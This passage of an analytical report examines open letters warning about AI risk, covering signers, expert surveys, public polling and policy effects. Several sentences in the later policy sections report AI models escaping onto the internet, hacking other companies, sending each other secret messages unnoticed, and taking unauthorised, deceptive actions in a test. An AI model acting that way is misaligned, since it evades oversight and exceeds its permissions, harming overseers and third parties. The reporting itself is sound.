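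Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University, who also signed, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

They did share a belief that companies were developing AI too fast and that somebody ought to say so in public, but they had different audiences in mind. Reiner hoped the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious, and thought it had probably slowed them a little. The roboticist Alan Winfield was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted to alert the public. Their worries included systems that developers cannot understand, misinformation, lost jobs, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the concentration of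 power. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, had fears closer to the institute's own. He said that programmers normally release something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but that with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right".

These interviews show that some well-informed people signed the pause letter because they liked its general direction, though they accepted neither its claim nor its demand. Rosman described weighing the letter up and finding that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". It is therefore wrong to cite the letter's signatures as a count of experts who feared extinction, and nearly as wrong to cite them as a count of experts who wanted a pause. The extinction statement leaves less room for partial agreement because it is a single sentence, though Bruce Schneier signed it on roughly that basis.

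It is unclear how far the findings extend beyond the 37 people who took part. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and signers with reservations may have been keener to explain their views than those who simply agreed. MIT is overrepresented by design, and the sample includes none of the tens of thousands who signed later. By the time of the interviews, the letter had become controversial and no company had paused, so some signers may have remembered lower hopes than they had in March. The study is good evidence that many early signers had serious reservations, but it does not show what share of all signers did.

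The pacing statement also had signatories with very different beliefs about the danger. Its launch-day list includes Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who both warned of extinction that September, as well as Dean Ball. Unless Ball had changed his mind since 2025, his estimate of the danger was about a thousand times lower than Hubinger's.

### Shares of company staff

Anthropic employees make up almost half of the pacing statement's signatories. The table combines the launch-day copy of the list with a slightly later tally by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz published.

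| Employer | Signers in launch-day copy | Share of all signers | Signers in Trask's tally | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| Others | 18 | 2% | not counted | not counted | not counted |

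Trask counted signers by searching the statement's web page for each company's name. This can count a signer twice if their employer's name appears again beside a comment, but only about 70 signers had left comments, so the error is small.

The headcounts are a bigger problem, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles, some do not have one, and others leave a company without updating theirs. The resulting error seems small for Anthropic, since another figure, 5,300 employees in September 2026, is close to LinkedIn's. LinkedIn's count for OpenAI may be much less accurate, because one published figure for 2026 is 4,500 employees, less than half as many. If that figure is right, 7.8% of OpenAI's staff had signed, and most of the gap with Anthropic disappears. But it may be out of date, because OpenAI was growing quickly, so the true share is probably between 7.8% and the share based on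 LinkedIn's headcount.

Google's percentage has a different flaw. Trask divided the number of signers who listed Google as their employer by the number of staff at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but some of those signers work elsewhere in the company, such as in its cloud business. The 199 signers are less than 0.2% of Google's whole workforce, which is well over 100,000 people. Most readers would want to know what share of DeepMind's researchers signed, and neither figure measures that.

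Even exact percentages would not measure how many employees agreed with the statement. To sign, an employee had to hear about it, agree with it and be willing to go on the list. Imagine two companies where half the staff agree. At the first, 40% of staff hear about the statement in time, and half of those who hear and agree sign, so 10% of all staff sign. At the second, 20% hear about it and a third of those who hear and agree sign, or 3.3% of all staff. The shares differ about as much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do in the table, even though agreement is equally common at both imagined companies. Signing must also have felt safer at Anthropic, where management supported the statement, than at Meta.

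The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people. Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" across rival companies. That is a fair description of the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, who all signed, but it overstates agreement among the companies' staff as a whole, most of whom have not expressed a view.

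Most employees of these companies who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* had probably heard of it. The count on its website rose from 1,134 to 1,171 and then to 1,224 within about a day of the launch, and reached 1,324 by 2 August. About 86% of those signers were already included in the first count, which suggests that the organisers had gathered most of the names before the launch. Fewer than 200 more people signed over the next five days, although the statement was widely reported. Some of those who did not sign may have thought that one more name would make no difference.

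### Surveys of the field

Checking whether signers represent AI researchers requires asking researchers who did not volunteer. In the largest attempt, in late 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. Katja Grace and her colleagues gave each participant only some of the questions and asked about extinction in three ways.

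| Question: what is the chance of this outcome? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The second row is also a reason to be wary of all three. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome in the first row, yet its median was twice as high. Researchers seem to have had no settled number in mind, and naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

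The survey supports the extinction statement fairly well. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even a researcher who gave the median estimate of 5% could sincerely sign the Center for AI Safety's statement. About 68% of participants nevertheless thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

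The survey indicates that the pause letter's demand was a minority position among published researchers in 2023, while the extinction statement's claim was close to the mainstream. AI Impacts asked participants what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred something slower than the current speed, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted it faster. Only about 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a pause.

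A survey with a 15% response rate has a selection problem too, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future. But the problem is milder than with an open letter, because participants did not have to endorse anything in public and could say the risk was zero. A more relevant gap is that AI Impacts could reach only people with a recent paper, and those who build models at frontier AI companies often publish little.

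Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts in 2025. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Field took this as a sign that better explanations might change minds. An equally plausible explanation is that people who find the subject unconvincing don't read about it.

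Field's survey cannot show whether researchers became more worried after 2023, because he did not repeat AI Impacts' questions and surveyed only 111 experts. Even if those experts had been picked at random, the 78% figure could easily be eight points off in either direction. Both surveys also came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before a thousand employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research.

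## Effects on public opinion

The organisers of these statements also hoped to reach people outside the field. Polls mostly measure how many people agree with a statement once a pollster has described it to them, not whether it had already reached them or changed their views. Agreement can be high even if hardly anyone had heard of the statement, or if those who agree had held the same view for years. Most of the relevant polls cover only the United States.

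### Who heard the warnings

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. That figure includes people who had heard about chatbots, jobs or data centres, so it is a poor measure of how many had heard of an open letter.

Few people seem to have searched online for more information about the warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. These figures fit the researchers' case against extinction warnings, but they don't prove that people missed the news, since someone who had just read about AI and extinction on the front page of The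 Times had little reason to search for the phrase.

According to a study of headlines described in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), newspapers wrote about AI more often and more negatively after ChatGPT's launch. Because the study compared coverage before and after the launch, it cannot show how much the pause letter or the extinction statement contributed to the change, or how long newspapers kept writing about extinction afterwards.

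A small series of surveys comes closer to measuring what the public took in. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risk, asks about 300 Americans at a time to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts how many mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. The Observatory published the results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

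| Survey | Share naming AI | Some events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | Not applicable |
| April 2023 | 12% | GPT-4, pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | Extinction statement, AI Safety Summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | Superintelligence statement |
| 2026 (latest) | 34% | Hugging Face breach, pacing statement |

The extinction statement got the most dramatic headlines of the four, but the share rose by only three points in the year that included it. Because the samples were small, the true change could have been anything from a slight fall to a rise of about eight points. The increases since April 2024 are larger and harder to attribute to chance. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" of widely reported incidents caused the latest increase.

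It also warns that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself, because the method is rough and some participants don't take the question seriously. The participants come from Prolific, a survey platform whose American users are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. The trend is more informative than the figure itself, provided Prolific's users have not changed much.

### Agreement with the pause letter

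On 3 April 2023, within a week of the first news reports about the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov introduced the question by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

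Critics suspected that the introduction had pushed people towards saying yes, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people a few days later and gave each person one of three wordings at random. The think tank Rethink Priorities also asked about the pause that month, as did the Existential Risk Observatory, whose figures come from a survey described below.

| Poll in April 2023 | What people read before answering | Support | Oppose |
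|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Not applicable | 24% "yes" | 39% "no" |

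The introduction made little difference in YouGov's test. Support on the identical question fell by more than that between the two polls, from 69% to 61%, perhaps because the second poll had a different sample, which had answered different questions beforehand.

The answers a poll offers seem to matter most. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 20% of people chose, and the Observatory offered "maybe", which 37% chose. The neutral answer is a better explanation for the lower support Rethink Priorities found than its more balanced introduction, which it thinks may be the reason. When YouGov added the critics' view, support fell by only one point. Many Americans apparently lean towards a pause without having thought much about it, and they count as supporters only if the poll doesn't offer an answer like "neutral" or "maybe".

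Leaving out undecided people raises the reported level of support. Among people with an opinion in YouGov's first poll, 84% supported a pause. AI Impacts lists another YouGov result in which 80% did, but the four answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as unsure. AI Impacts also warns that several organisations that commission such polls, including Rethink Priorities, may have agendas.

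Even so, supporters outnumbered opponents in every version except the Observatory's. In the Rethink Priorities survey of 2,444 adults, they did so in every demographic group. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, while party loyalty made little difference.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults through Prolific on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after the extinction statement came out, and adjusted the results to match the whole population. Participants read the full statement, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against.

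Such figures are probably a little too high because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents. Rethink Priorities varied the order of the answers, but everyone read the same claim. A stricter test would give half the participants a statement with the opposite meaning and count how many agreed. If one person in ten agrees with any statement, agreement among the rest would be 54%, still a majority. If one in five does, 49% of the rest would agree and 33% would disagree.

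Some claims about AI are so easy to accept that agreement with them means very little. In surveys compiled by AI Impacts, 91% of respondents agreed in 2023 that AI "requires careful management", and 83% had already agreed in 2018.

People could agree with the extinction statement without worrying much about AI day to day. In the same June survey, 68% of people worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, only 23.4% of those who disagreed explained their view by rejecting the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many argued that other threats were more imminent, as Seth Lazar and his colleagues had.

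There is also some evidence that people already held these views before the statement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 Americans, 61% said AI could threaten the future of civilisation. Reason magazine dates the poll to 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement's launch.

### Measuring the fear of extinction

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. All of these results come from April 2023:

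| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? (YouGov) | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to end humanity? (YouGov) | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| How likely is this within 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | 22% at least moderately likely |
| How likely is this within 10 years? (Rethink Priorities) | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which three events could cause extinction within 100 years? (Existential Risk Observatory) | 12% named AI |
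| Which of these is the most likely cause of extinction? (Rethink Priorities) | 4% chose AI |

These answers are consistent, since someone can be somewhat concerned about AI, think of nuclear war first, and expect neither soon. But they allow a campaigner to report truthfully that nearly half of Americans fear extinction from AI, and a sceptic that hardly any of them consider it the main threat.

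Naming a danger also makes it seem more worrying. YouGov found that 43% of people were concerned about human extinction from any cause, but slightly more were concerned about extinction from AI alone. AI researchers gave similarly inconsistent answers when a survey named loss of control as the cause.

Fewer people were concerned that AI would end humanity than were concerned about either of the risks that signers compared it to in the extinction statement. Two-thirds were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and 53% that a pandemic would.

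Asking for a number also changes the results. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%. In April, most people had chosen "not at all likely" or only slightly likely for the next 10 and 50 years. The longer period may explain part of the difference, but many people who answer 15% probably don't mean odds of about one in seven.

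The response options can affect a poll's results as much as the question's wording. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of Americans were concerned about this in summer 2025. Participants could say they were extremely, very or somewhat concerned, or not concerned at all, so anyone slightly worried had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and no concern. YouGov also offered "not very concerned", which 23% chose in April 2023.

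### The poll released with the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute published its own poll with the superintelligence statement, for which the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The figures below come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the breakdown in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

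| How superhuman AI should be developed | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| No answer in these categories | About 4% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines people who wanted superhuman AI never to be built with those who first wanted confirmation that it was safe. This is reasonable, since both groups opposed building it now. But the institute described the second group's condition as "scientific agreement", while the answer in the pollster's report does not mention scientists. The poll is therefore better evidence of public support for the statement's demand for safety than for its demand for a scientific consensus.

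Max Tegmark's claim in the launch release, where Hardin quotes him, is much less careful. He said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he could get only by counting everyone who had not answered "as quickly as possible", including people who were content with normal business processes or undecided. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% who did give that answer as supporters of the status quo. But companies were already developing AI through normal business processes, so 16% is at least as good an estimate of support for the status quo.

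Before answering, participants read a description of superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against developing it. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but also that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. The answers therefore show what people think after a short briefing from a campaign group's pollster. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on attitudes to AI (AIMS), described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, participants instead forecast when superintelligence would arrive without being given a definition of it. Omitting the definition avoids steering participants, but nobody can be sure what they had in mind.

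Some answers to the institute's poll were not carefully considered. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73% of respondents and an immediate pause by 64%, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have agreed to whatever sounded cautious. The potential extinction of humanity was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI according to 23%, though some of them probably misread the double negative.

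Bryson Gillette finished the interviews for its poll more than two weeks before the superintelligence statement came out, so the poll can show that many people already agreed with the statement's demand, but not that the statement persuaded anyone.

### Trends since 2021

The best long-running series of polls on attitudes to AI comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its latest survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), includes the earlier results.

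| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely moved since. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out during those eight months. In the same period, ChatGPT spread to millions of people, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Each of these events could have made people more concerned, and each led to news stories about the others, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise the letter and statement caused.

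Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about AI in April and again in early June, after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. Worry hardly changed. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50% would mean no difference. This is evidence against a sudden jump caused by the extinction statement, but people had had only a few days to hear about it, and Pew measures something slightly different from daily worry.

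Much of the rise may therefore have happened before mid-April, which makes ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter the main possible causes. An ordinary poll could not separate the effects of GPT-4 and the letter, because they came out only eight days apart.

If expert statements generally raised concern on this measure, the superintelligence statement of October 2025 should have done so. Concern went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. The later survey came a month before the pacing statement, so it can't measure that statement's effect. Pew's question is also an imprecise measure of these effects, since someone could fear superintelligence and still be excited about AI in daily life.

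Fear of extinction from AI did not rise steadily after 2023. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about it in April 2023, but only 37% were in a March 2025 poll that the Future of Life Institute cites. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. By contrast, the Existential Risk Observatory found more people naming AI as a cause of extinction without prompting. Both trends could be real if fewer people were vaguely worried about AI but more saw it as one of the main dangers.

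By 2026 Americans had become more pessimistic about AI in other ways. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. Most of these concerns are about work and everyday life, which people can learn about from their own experience without open letters.

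### Experiments on persuasion

An experiment can avoid the attribution problem by randomly choosing who sees a statement. YouGov's wording test did this on a small scale. Of the people who read about the pause letter, 61% supported a pause, compared with 57% of those who did not read about it. With roughly 333 people in each group, a 95% interval for the effect runs from about −3.5 to +11.5 points, so reading about the letter may have had no effect or a substantial one. YouGov would have needed around 2,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of four points. Some people in the comparison group had probably already heard of the letter, which would make its effect look smaller.

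Other studies with weaker designs found larger changes. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, 500 American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video about the danger, such as an interview with Elon Musk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In the same group's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, 300 Americans saw news items from April 2023 or earlier, some of which argued for the pause. The share who wanted AI labs to pause rose from 24% to 39%. It reached 54% among those who watched Stuart Russell, a signer of the letter, argue for the pause on CNN, but fell in one group that saw a Fox News item.

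Neither study had a control group. Participants answered the same questions before and after viewing or reading an item, in one sitting, and could easily guess how the researchers expected their answers to change. Only about 50 people viewed or read each item. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did randomly assign participants to groups in their experiments on distraction, and headlines about catastrophe only slightly raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing one.

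A longer argument might persuade people more than an open letter or short statement. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered a survey before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The share who wanted to make the risk a global priority had little room to grow, and rose from 93% to 96%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. Newcomers seem easier to persuade, but these newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about AI extinction risk and may not be typical.

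The organisers put much of their effort into collecting impressive names, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether the names affect public opinion. A simple test would show randomly assigned groups the extinction statement signed by no one, by company heads or by professors, and ask about their views again some weeks later. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) used this kind of design in a representative American survey, varying both the message and its source. However, its messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, not extinction.

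Research on scientific consensus has a similar gap. According to one theory, the gateway belief model, people who learn that scientists agree about something become more likely to believe it themselves, and then to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* describes two experiments in which consensus messages about beneficial AI indirectly increased support for AI research. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on extinction risk.

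Research on climate change gives some idea of how expert warnings about AI might affect public opinion. Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate changes their view of what scientists think much more than it changes their support for policies. Experts warning about AI also have less agreement to cite, because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction, while nearly all climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet.

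A warning can also affect policy preferences by changing whom people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that, in the 2023 AIMS data, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some kinds of it. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were also more likely to support these measures, while those who trusted companies to develop it safely were less likely to. These are correlations, so they do not show that raising someone's fear would change their view of a ban. But they suggest that a warning signed by company heads could increase support for restrictions by making AI seem more dangerous, and reduce it by making AI developers seem more responsible.

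Campaigners have also compared extinction with other messages. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with both sides began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face breach, and only then reached catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond this way, but the two findings are consistent, since a danger may be easier to believe when it follows from something familiar. The extinction statement raised catastrophe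 without first mentioning current problems, though voters were not its main audience.

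## Effects on governments and companies

A government can act on a warning that most voters never noticed. It is hard to tell when this has happened, because officials seldom give all their reasons. The best evidence is an official text that quotes a statement, since whoever drafted the text must have read the statement and found it useful. Praise from a single official is weaker evidence, and a law passed after the statement is weaker still. Even a quotation may not show that the statement changed policy, because politicians like to quote people who support what they already planned to do.

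### The first responses, 2023–24

Governments took many steps on AI in the year and a half after the pause letter, but most of these built on work that began before it.

| Measure | Link to a statement | What had started earlier |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing, May 2023 | Senators asked witnesses about the pause letter | Another Senate hearing on AI's risks, two weeks before the letter |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the extinction statement the week before | His talks with AI company heads in May |
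| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Sunak announced it in the same speech | A £100 million taskforce, announced in April |
| US executive order, October 2023 | None in the text | A White House blueprint (2022) and a federal risk framework (January 2023) |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No direct link | The same federal framework |
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | Twelve parliamentarians working on it answered the pause letter | The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 |

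Twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter on 17 April 2023. They thought parts of it were too alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and asked for a world summit. They also promised rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The letter did not introduce this idea, because the EU's governments had already included such models in their draft of the AI Act in December 2022. It may have strengthened the Parliament's version, which members were still writing. ChatGPT is at least as good an explanation, because the original proposal regulated AI mainly according to its use, and a chatbot has too many uses to list.

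That September, von der Leyen (2023) read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. As president of the European Commission, she was the most senior European official to quote it. Her proposals were mostly existing policy. She urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act soon, but negotiators were already due to meet on 2 October, according to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. She also proposed a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. France and Canada had suggested a similar panel in 2018. Her one new announcement was that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers, which would speed up AI development if it had any effect.

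Sunak had also taken up the issue before the extinction statement. On 24 May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed "existential threats" among the dangers they had discussed. All three men signed the statement six days later. Sunak then assured the public that the government was looking at the matter carefully, and in June he announced the summit. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

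The letters were less closely tied to policy in Washington. Sam Altman told senators in May that the pause letter was framed wrongly, but they had invited him mainly because of ChatGPT. President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. Bruce Reed, a senior aide who worked on the order, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Reed was presumably half joking, but presidents do hear about dangers from many sources.

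The summits' one lasting effect on companies came from the second, held in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do if they reached them. As a result, Meta published a policy in 2025 in which it promised to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. The warnings of 2023 therefore contributed to Meta's written commitment, though each step between them also had other causes.

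### A veto and a reversal

California came closest to enacting a strict law based on the warnings. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and made them legally liable for certain catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

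California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger and that the bill could give the public false confidence. Conditions for such a law were unusually good in California, where most of the AI companies are based and where the organiser of the extinction statement was lobbying for the bill. The statement's signatures were not enough to persuade Newsom, who had also heard from the companies.

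A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, also by Wiener, that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December 2025, after its governor insisted on amendments that brought the state's law closer to California's. Both laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure and do not stop a company from training any particular model.

The US federal government moved away from regulating AI in 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January. Executive orders can be issued and revoked quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress. In December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The American AI safety institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, and its British counterpart became the AI Security Institute.

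The British institute has nevertheless been useful to people who fear loss of control. In August 2026 it reported that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised and apparently deceptive actions on the internet during a routine test, according to 刘 (2026), *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### From open letters to incidents

One American bill quotes two of the four main statements. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez*, 2026). In its findings, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) cites the pause letter by title and quotes its four rhetorical questions and its demand. It also quotes the superintelligence statement's demand,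 attributing it to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders.

Sanders's bill would allow data centre construction to resume only after Congress had passed laws to review AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth and protect households from higher electricity bills. He used the two statements as expert support for this programme, although neither asked for a halt to data centre construction and many of their signers would not see the programme as their own. He introduced the bill before that summer's hacking incidents, so they cannot explain his initial interest in a pause.

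His arguments changed after those incidents. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause. He first cited the news that researchers had used AI to create new viruses, and the models that had escaped and hacked other companies. He then quoted the pacing statement without naming it, and described its request as "a pause button", which is blunter than anything the signers had written. He also quoted the companies' own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, including the one Meta had made after Seoul.

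Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, cites no open letter. It says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

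In under six months, the same senator switched his main evidence from letters to incidents. His demand still resembles the superintelligence statement, which he quoted in March. The incidents probably explain why he proposed a ban in September, while the earlier campaign helps explain why he chose a ban on superintelligence over, say, stricter cybersecurity rules.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is stricter than the October superintelligence statement in two ways. Its ban is permanent, with no provision for lifting it once scientists and the public agree. It also defines superintelligence much more broadly. The statement concerned AI that outperforms people at essentially all tasks, while the bill covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on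 sale might meet the bill's definition, as Dean Ball had feared.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would forbid systems with "precursor characteristics" such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

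Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed by name Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill the same month, but it was a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support.

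On 3 September five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That phrase nearly repeats the title of the employees' statement, published five weeks before, so the legislators had very likely read it, though they mention only the incidents in their joint statement, which the New York State Assembly published. The employees had addressed the federal government, but the legislators addressed the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

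### The White House Accord

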